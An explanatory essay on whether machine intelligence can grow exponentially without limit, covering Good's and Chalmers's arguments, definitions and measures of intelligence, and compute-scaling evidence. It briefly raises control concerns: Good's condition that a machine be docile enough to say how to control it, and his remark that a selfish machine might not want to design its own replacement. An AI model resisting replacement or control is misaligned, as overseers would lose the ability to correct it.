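# Whether intelligence can grow exponentially without limit

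## The claim that each level of intelligence unlocks the next

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines that improve machines. People can build computers that do some intellectual work. If they one day build a computer that does all such work better than they do, it can take over the job of building computers, and whatever it builds can take over from it. Many who accept that this loop is possible also expect it to produce exponential growth, meaning growth by the same percentage in every equal period, like money at compound interest. Some add that this growth has no limit. The loop, the exponential growth and the lack of a limit are separate claims, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

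In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical change approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, according to a 1958 account by fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman intelligence and wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

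### Good's argument

The standard form of the loop comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any person and can design a machine better than itself.

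The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out that last step in *The Singularity*. People design the first ultraintelligent machine, which is a better designer than they are. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people can design, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. He attached a condition that many quotations leave out, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

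Good had already sketched a simpler route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A much larger budget would then produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a little more money would produce a baby Newton. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a cheaper and larger machine. His guess for all this was 1978. In 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the century ended. The missed dates show that he underrated the difficulty of building the first machine, but they are poor evidence about the loop, which starts only once that machine exists.

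Good compared his machine with "any man", one person at a time, but large teams build modern AI systems, using decades of other people's results. A machine that beats each engineer individually might still do worse than all of them together. Running thousands of copies of the machine could close that gap, but the number of copies would then account for part of the progress that Good credited to intelligence. He also didn't say how much better each machine would be than the one before. A second machine that is only slightly better than the first satisfies every step of his reasoning, and so does a third that improves on the second by half as much.

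### Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that a critic would have to say which premise fails. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon (within decades) be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

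One of Chalmers's arguments that AI will arrive is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to manage it too. The move to AI+ depends on how people create AI. Most software improves after its first version, and he expects the same of a program that learns. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level mind, offers no similar way to improve on the result, and neither does copying a brain in ever finer detail.

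The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop, which Chalmers lays out as a chain of machines. If each machine can build another that beats it by at least the margin by which the first AI+ beat its makers, the chain eventually reaches AI++. This requires an increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The gains must also add up to AI++, which Chalmers ensures by treating the margin as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundredfold. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth gain passes the hundredfold mark.

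The claim also depends on machines using their ability to design more intelligent ones. Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. He thinks a lack of motive or a ban is more likely to stop the process than any limit on ability. In 1962, Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

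Chalmers notes that the chain does not have to continue forever, because a hundred links would be enough if they reached superintelligence. His argument is therefore much more modest than the popular claim that intelligence grows exponentially without limit.

### Four assumptions in the popular claim

The popular claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. There is one quantity, intelligence, of which a machine can have more or less.
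2. Having more of it makes still more obtainable.
3. The percentage gain per round does not shrink.
4. No ceiling is near. (Read literally, "without limit" requires that there be no ceiling anywhere.)

If today's best designer has an intelligence score of 100, and every designer builds a successor that scores 10% higher, the score reaches 259 after ten rounds, about 11,700 after fifty, and close to 1.4 million after a hundred.

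The score of 100 might be an average over programming, mathematics and the choice of experiments. A successor that gains 30% in programming and nothing elsewhere also raises the average by 10%. But if programming counts for only a tenth of the total, the same machine has gained 3%. Without a single quantity, or at least an agreed weighting, "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning, and neither does the curve. Chalmers avoids this problem by dropping the word "intelligence" and applying the argument to one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. Anyone interested in scientific or political ability must then show that it rises along with programming ability.

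A more intelligent machine is also not necessarily better at building intelligent machines. A machine that scores 110 might beat its makers at every puzzle they set it, yet know no more than they did about how to build a machine. It would then build another machine that scores 110, and the series would end after one step.

Shrinking gains are a less obvious obstacle to exponential growth, because progress never stops. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain is followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine scores higher than its maker, but the total gain never reaches 22%. If the gain in each round is instead 10% divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), the score eventually passes every level, but it takes more than 600 rounds to double. That growth has no limit, but it is far slower than exponential.

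If intelligence had a ceiling of 150, the machines would reach it in the fifth round. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives tic-tac-toe as the simplest real case of a ceiling, because perfect strategies are easy to learn and more intelligence cannot improve on them. The whole world is richer than tic-tac-toe, and Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of any scale that covers it, though he admits he cannot rule it out. In 1962, Good worried about a much lower ceiling, where machines would translate and write poetry very quickly but without inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

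In the toy case, growth is measured per round rather than per year. A steady 10% gain per round is exponential over time only if every round takes equally long. Growth is slower than exponential if rounds lengthen as the problems get harder, and faster than exponential if they shorten because the designers work more quickly.

### The loop in present-day AI

Good imagined one machine designing another. Today's version of the claim involves AI models. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, rather than on rules written by a programmer, as in older programs. During training, a computer sets these numbers by running the model on examples or tasks, measuring how well it did, changing the numbers slightly so that it would have done better, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Compute is the computing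 power that developers use to train or run a model.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. In AI, the word usually refers to the method for training or running a model. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. To see whether a model has improved, they test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and measure the share it solves.

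An AI system can contribute to this process at many points. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that it might, among other things, design better chips, make training cheaper, make training produce a more capable model, or rewrite the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, even when humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon taper off.

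The question became practical because AI systems now do part of AI research. According to AP's summary (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative.

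### Better thinking, faster thinking, more thinkers

A research effort that runs on machines can grow without any machine becoming more intelligent, because the machines can think faster or there can be more of them. Much of the disagreement about intelligence explosions comes from confusing these kinds of growth.

In the best-known illustration, Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at a single human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He calls a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and reserves "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. The dog example is persuasive about minds that can't do the work to begin with, but it doesn't extend to a fast copy of a good engineer, since good engineers do solve problems when they have more time.

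In theory, speed alone could produce runaway growth, though the laws of physics would eventually stop it. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, set out this argument in 1985. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and notes that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa.

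How much a faster thinker gains also depends on what it has to wait for. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster, for example, still has to wait as long for a reaction to finish. Hutter considers a simulated society whose members and surroundings all speed up together. Its members would notice no change, except that the world outside the simulation would seem to slow down. If only the thinker speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation. Hutter thinks its decisions should improve, but perhaps only up to a point, because there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information.

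If extra computing power only adds more minds, each mind stays as limited as before. The group may still accomplish more, and Hutter allows that a large enough society might count as a superorganism with its own intelligence, as an ant colony seems to have. But he sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more people take part.

In practice, one kind of growth can be exchanged for another. If researchers halve the compute a model needs, they can run twice as many copies for the same money, and some efficiency gains also make each copy faster. For this reason, several recent mathematical models track efficiency instead of intelligence, which is far harder to measure. Efficiency multiplied by available compute gives the amount of AI labour. Ord objects that such a model describes an explosion of labour and is not really a model of an intelligence explosion. He accepts it as something like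 a lower bound, because the same labour could go into making the systems more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

### Three meanings of "without limit"

Strictly, "without limit" means that the process eventually passes every level. An exponential that never stopped would do this while staying finite at every date. Steeper curves can pass every level before some fixed date, and Hutter reserves the term "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. Hardly anyone predicts this. Chalmers and Hutter both expect physics to prevent it, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will happen. Researchers who write equations for such curves generally expect the equations to stop fitting reality before that point.

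A more common meaning is "very far beyond humans". Chalmers's AI++ fits this, as does a target that the philosopher David Thorstad reports from other writers in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a machine with a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. Intelligence could have a ceiling and still reach that level. Growth would have to continue for a long stretch, though, and exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. With a doubling every two years, it takes twenty.

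The weakest meaning is only that progress runs faster than before for a time. Good came close to this meaning in 1962, when he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". It implies little about the shape of the growth curve, but such a speedup could still matter enormously. Ord observes that if AI made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, with many of the dangers of an explosion.

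Evidence of a period of fast growth does not alone support the stronger meanings. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or faster for much of that time. A well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projects that it will level off later this century.

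## What intelligence is, and whether the definitions allow a maximum

Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Hutter cites a collection of more than seventy definitions. Whether it has a maximum depends partly on the definition. Some definitions have a top score only because of how the scale was set, which is no evidence about how intelligent a machine could become. Others reflect a real limit, such as how much anyone can learn from ten examples.

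### A factor found among people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across mental tests of all kinds. For example, people who are good at word puzzles are, on average, also good at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists study such results with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated scores. The general factor, or g, is the one that all the tests share.

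Psychologists have long disagreed about what g is. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quotes the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who called intelligence "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". This description suggests that g is a property of the brain, and that raising it would raise every test score. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores can also arise without such a property, if each test draws on a large random sample of many small, unrelated abilities. Any two tests then share some abilities, and people who are strong in those do well on both. On Thomson's account, g summarises the scores but does not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Both accounts predict the correlations, so the correlations alone cannot show which is right.

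In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet makes a related point by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People's results in sprints, marathons, swimming and sit-ups would all correlate, and factor analysis would show a general factor of physical fitness, analogous to g in intelligence tests. That would not mean a very fit person could do any physical task, such as working on the surface of Venus. Fitness tests cover only what human bodies can do, just as intelligence tests cover only what human minds can do.

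g describes differences between people, so it need not apply to anything else. A car can outrun a person but cannot do a sit-up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models (AI models that learn from text) can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but they deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. A high score may go along with many other abilities in people, but it may not in a machine.

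Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, sets no maximum for intelligence, because a g score, like an IQ, gives a person's position relative to other people. A test with sixty questions has a top score, but that is a limit of the test, and the method doesn't show how far above the best human a machine could go.

### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine, animal or person. They define it as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula. The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent then takes an action.

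In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads. It then sees the coins and gets a reward if it was right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with these symbols:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
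- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that its rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
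- K(μ) is the environment's complexity. It is the length, in binary digits or bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. An agent that earned half the possible reward in the two simple environments and none in the complex one would score about 0.078. An agent that earned all the possible reward in the complex environment and none in the others would score about 0.000001.

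These weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, but Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and makes the fifth 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well in simple environments, which count most toward its score. Different weights would rank agents differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

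No score can exceed 1, because no environment gives more than 1 in reward and the weights add up to at most 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for a slightly different version of the measure, every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Scores are above 0 because one environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and below 1 because another always gives none.

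The highest score belongs to AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter devised in 2000. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that fit what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, works through the possible futures in each, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the weights depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, and no general method can find this length. Finding it would mean ruling out every shorter program, including those still running, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish.

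Real programs can nevertheless score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove this with a program that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for a certain number of steps and then does anything. In their version of the measure, distant rewards count for very little, so a program with a long enough table loses almost nothing. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

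The maximum score of 1 is a convention, so it doesn't by itself show that intelligence has a maximum. If environments could give rewards of up to 1,000, the top score could be 1,000 times higher without any change in the agents. Hutter shows that a change of scale can even remove the maximum. If a chess program's score I approaches 1, the score for perfect play, replacing I with 1/(1−I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. The new score grows without limit as the program approaches perfect play, even though the program is hardly improving any more. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he also suggests that a tiny lead might be decisive in a society of near-perfect agents, as split seconds are in sport.

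Part of the bound is real, though. When two fair coins are tossed, nobody can expect to guess the number of heads correctly more than half the time, however intelligent they are, because there is no further pattern to find. More generally, if rewards are limited and the environments and their weights are fixed, there is a best expected result. If rewards could grow forever, as a count of proved theorems can, there might be no top score. The maximum therefore depends on these assumptions, and its existence doesn't show how far below it people are.

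The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, so complexity hardly depends on the choice. An environment's weight can depend on it heavily, because the weight halves with every added bit, and a translator of only 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million.

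Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct machines that give one odd environment nearly all the weight. In one example, that environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action decides whether it gets the full reward or nothing forever. Agents that happen to start with the right action score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. On some machines, an AIXI built for a different machine scores almost nothing. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

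Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that the ranking is subjective. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI copes better with badly chosen weights if it explores more by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, but its score still depends on the weights. Each reference machine has its own maximum, and an agent close to one maximum may be far from another.

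### Efficiency at learning

Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can buy it. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, a program can become very good at a known task and still be helpless with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, the contribution to the score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

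Chollet weights each task by its value to people and averages over a chosen set of tasks. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that does best in training also does well enough in the final test, and close to 1 if that program is almost no help in that test. Prior knowledge is the share of the shortest solution that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received during training, divided by the length of that solution.

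Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and that two learners start with 40 of those bits and need the other 60. One learner absorbs everything at first sight, so its prior knowledge and experience, as fractions of the solution's length, add up to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The other must see everything three times. Chollet counts the repeats, because the information is still new to that learner, so its total is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. If both reach the same skill, the slow learner's score is less than half the fast learner's. Apart from lucky guesses, no learner can beat the fast one at learning this solution, because the missing 60 bits must come from experience.

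Maximum efficiency would then mean taking in all relevant information the first time it appears. This limit is more than a choice of scale, because no system can extract information that the examples do not contain. The exact scores are less firmly grounded, because Chollet measures programs on a fixed reference machine and says that the values of the tasks are subjective.

Thorstad suggests Chollet's definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring skills, as one way to measure the intelligence that is supposed to explode. On a fixed set of tasks, this efficiency could not grow forever, but a machine's other abilities could. A machine at the limit of efficiency could still think faster, remember more or learn tasks that no human can. Chollet's formula leaves out computing time and energy, though he lists them as possible additions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions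 whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as a sign of intelligence.

In 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound. In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further work hardly matters once the ball is nearly a sphere.

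Towell, a blogger, takes this to mean that people are already near the bound, and objects that they are near it only for the kinds of problem they evolved to solve. People can keep about seven items in mind at once. Writing five hundred variables in a notebook doesn't let them see a pattern that appears only when all five hundred are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does have a skill that people lack. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures, so it is poor evidence that machines learn more efficiently than people. It fits the view that a machine can far outperform people without beating them on Chollet's measure.

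### Doubts about a single quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any one number can measure general intelligence. To calculate one, somebody would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and combine the results. Similarly reasonable models might give the same system very different scores. Without a scale, they note, intelligence itself cannot grow exponentially.

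The problem is worse for AI than for people because AI's abilities are so uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this unevenness "strange intelligence". An AI system can be far better than people in one field and far worse in another. Even within one field, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

This argument is strongest when one ability rises and another falls. If a new system beats the old one at every task, it ranks higher under any weighting of the tasks. The weights then affect only how much higher it ranks, as in the earlier example where the same gain in programming counted as either 10% or 3%.

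The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, imply that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. This seems to rule out general intelligence. For example, suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third. There are eight such sequences. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for four of them. A program that always predicts the opposite is also right for four, and so is a program with any other fixed rule.

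The result depends on counting every possible problem equally. Chollet replies that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is a specialised environment, and that the problems people meet in it are far from an even sample of all possible problems. Objects don't vanish at random, for example, and the past is some guide to the future. A learner whose assumptions fit such regularities can do better than others across a very wide range of real problems. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one attempt to formalise such an assumption.

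In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite the same theorems to argue for specialised machines. They add that a system that spreads limited energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The theorems do not establish this argument about energy. It is also strongest when tasks have nothing in common, because a general learner can learn any structure they share once and reuse it many times.

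Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had started a public quarrel on the subject in December 2025 by saying on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), he argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them. He gave chess as an example of human weakness, because people lack the memory to search through enough positions.

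Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models could, in theory, learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

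Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) answer that people always have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Chollet had already collected examples of this. People quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They are good at navigation and packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

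LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that finite minds specialise. LeCun is talking about what people can do with the brains and time they have, and Hassabis about what the same kind of system could learn without those limits. Neither position sets a limit on machine intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues want to build machines that can learn to outperform humans at anything important that people do, and also take on tasks that humans cannot. They propose to judge these machines by how quickly the machines adapt to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency. One can therefore reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect machines to far exceed people.

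### A flawless chess engine and a child

A program that played perfect chess and did nothing else would have reached a true maximum at chess, while a seven-year-old who had just learned the rules would be far from it. Definitions of intelligence differ on how much reaching that maximum counts toward intelligence.

Psychometrics scores a child's intelligence relative to that of other children. It can't score a program that can take only one test, because general intelligence, or g, is what a person's results on many tests have in common.

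On Legg and Hutter's measure, the child almost certainly scores higher than the chess engine. If chess is the 20-bit environment in the earlier example, perfect play earns the engine about a millionth of a point, and the child can beat that with a little success at anything simple. The measure also adds up rewards over time, so the child gets credit for what it learns later. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a crude learning program. That program keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and tries a random action one time in ten. But if the reference machine had an extremely short program for chess, the chess engine could outscore the child. Few people would accept such a reference machine, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

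By Chollet's definition, a game engine that has the complete solution to its game has next to no intelligence. If programmers gave it the solution, it had nothing left to learn. If a learning program discovered the solution through practice, any intelligence belongs to that program, not to the engine it produced. A child who learns to play decently in ten lessons is more intelligent by this definition, despite playing far worse than the engine.

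Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not rank chess machines and people on a single scale of intelligence, though they grant that the machines are narrower by almost any plausible measure.

Perfection at one task is not enough for general intelligence under any of these accounts. Nor does a ceiling on one task limit intelligence as a whole, because a machine that has mastered chess can turn to something else. We cannot work out from the definitions how far human intelligence is from the maximum, or whether the world has an endless supply of problems on which more intelligence would help. Hutter thinks there may be no limit to how much richer the real world is than chess, in which case the scale of intelligence might have no upper end, but he admits that this argument is hard to make rigorous.

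## Whether intelligence can be measured on a scale where growth rates mean something

Intelligence can grow exponentially only on a scale whose ratios mean something. Money has such a scale, because £200 is twice £100 in any currency. Most scales for intelligence or AI progress don't have meaningful ratios, and the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

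In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales according to which comparisons between their numbers make sense.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner who came second in a race was faster than the one who came fourth, but not necessarily twice as fast. Any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good, so places 1, 2, 3 and 4 could become 1, 10, 11 and 500. A growth curve on an ordinal scale can go up or down, but its shape depends on which labels are chosen.

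On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is set by convention. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, while the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%. On both scales, a further rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is a step of the same size as the first. An interval scale can therefore show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down, but not by what percentage the total has grown.

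A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length, money and compute do. Only here does "twice as much" hold in every choice of unit, and only here does a constant percentage growth rate mean anything. (On an interval scale, somebody could still discover that each gain is 10% larger than the one before. That is an exponential curve with an unknown constant added.)

### What an IQ of 200 means

Early intelligence tests used a ratio, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. But this was a ratio of ages, not abilities, and it made no sense for adults, since a typical sixty-year-old does not reason twice as well as a typical thirty-year-old.

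Modern IQ tests score people by rank. Psychologists give the questions to a large sample of people, put the results in order, and fit them to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98% gets 130. An IQ of 200 would mean a rank of one in 76 billion, about nine times the number of people alive, rather than twice the ability of an average person.

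The ratio between two IQs depends on the choice of 100 as the average and 15 as the standard deviation. On that scale, the one person in 76 billion who scores 200 has twice the average score. If psychologists had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 1,167, or 2.3 times the average.

Equal gaps between IQ scores may not represent equal differences in intelligence, because the scoring method produces the bell shape. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. IQ is therefore strictly an ordinal scale, although psychologists often treat it as an interval scale.

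IQ is a poor scale for growth of any kind. If everyone got better at every question, test makers would rank people again and the average would still be 100. IQ also could not track the progress of a machine that already outperformed everyone in the sample used for the ranking.

### Chess ratings and betting odds

Games offer a firmer basis, because the results show how often one player beats another. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns these results into numbers. The difference between two ratings, D, predicts the odds between the players:

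odds = 10^(D/400)

| Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

(A draw counts as half a win.)

Suppose a program starts level with a human player who never improves, and gains 400 Elo points every ten years. The same results would make a straight line on a graph of its Elo rating and an exponential curve on a graph of its odds against that player, which would go from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000.

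In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Ord therefore objects to papers that call progress in computer chess merely linear, when they could equally have called it exponential. He leaves open which description is better, and even whether there is a fact of the matter.

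Strength is a ratio scale, but a narrow one that assumes odds multiply. If one player has 10 to 1 odds of beating a second, and the second has 10 to 1 odds of beating a third, the first should have 100 to 1 odds of beating the third. Real results fit this assumption only roughly. Equal steps in Elo also need not be equal amounts of skill. If someone's chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two steps are the same size in Elo terms. But according to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, this does not mean that the person has gained one unit of mathematical ability and then another.

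### Exponential computing power and linear results

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Processing speed and memory have grown exponentially for decades, but he finds that this has led "at best to linear growth in performance" on almost any measure. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

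His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected decades of records from five fields and compared performance with the computing power used. In each field, they found that multiplying the computing power by ten added a roughly constant amount to performance:

| Field | Measure | Change with ten times the computing power |
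|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F lower |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in offshore exploratory drilling | 43 percentage points higher |

Some of these results are much better supported than others. The Go figure is based on 104 observations, but the protein figure is based on only five, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues reviewed reported their computing power. They had planned to study four oil companies but had usable data only for BP. The BP figure also depends on a correction for drilling getting harder as the easy sites ran out.

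The chess and Go results look different when converted into odds. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by four. A hundred times the computing power multiplies them by sixteen, so if computing power grows exponentially, strength measured this way does too. On average, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year, so their odds against a fixed opponent grew by about 24% a year.

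This also shows a gap in Thorstad's reasoning. He says that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, then exponential growth in intelligence requires super-exponential growth in computing power, meaning growth at an ever-rising percentage rate. That is true if every tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount to intelligence, but not if it multiplies intelligence by a smaller fixed factor, such as four. For example, if intelligence were the square root of computing power, quadrupling computing power every two years would double intelligence every two years, which is exponential growth.

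The other three measures have a different problem. A protein score cannot exceed 100, and the best system in the data had already reached 92. A drilling success rate cannot exceed 100%, and a forecasting error cannot fall below zero. None of these measures could improve exponentially for long, however good the programs became, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence against exponential growth in ability.

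Weather forecasts support Thorstad's argument better when they are judged by how many days ahead they stay accurate, which is a ratio scale with no obvious maximum. According to the lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted, a five-day forecast needs about 700 times as much computing power to be as accurate as a three-day one, which is a poor return whatever curve is used to describe it.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the same data, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent. They found an exponent of 0.05 for both chess and Go. This number depends on the arbitrary zero of the Elo scale, so its small size does not show that returns diminish strongly. Adding 1,000 to every rating would make the exponent even smaller without changing the prediction for any game. The power law accounts for less of the variation than the earlier curve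 in chess (80% instead of 88%) but more in Go (63% instead of 49%), so the data do not settle which is right.

Thorstad's second argument relies on intuition. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he expects many readers to find that implausible.

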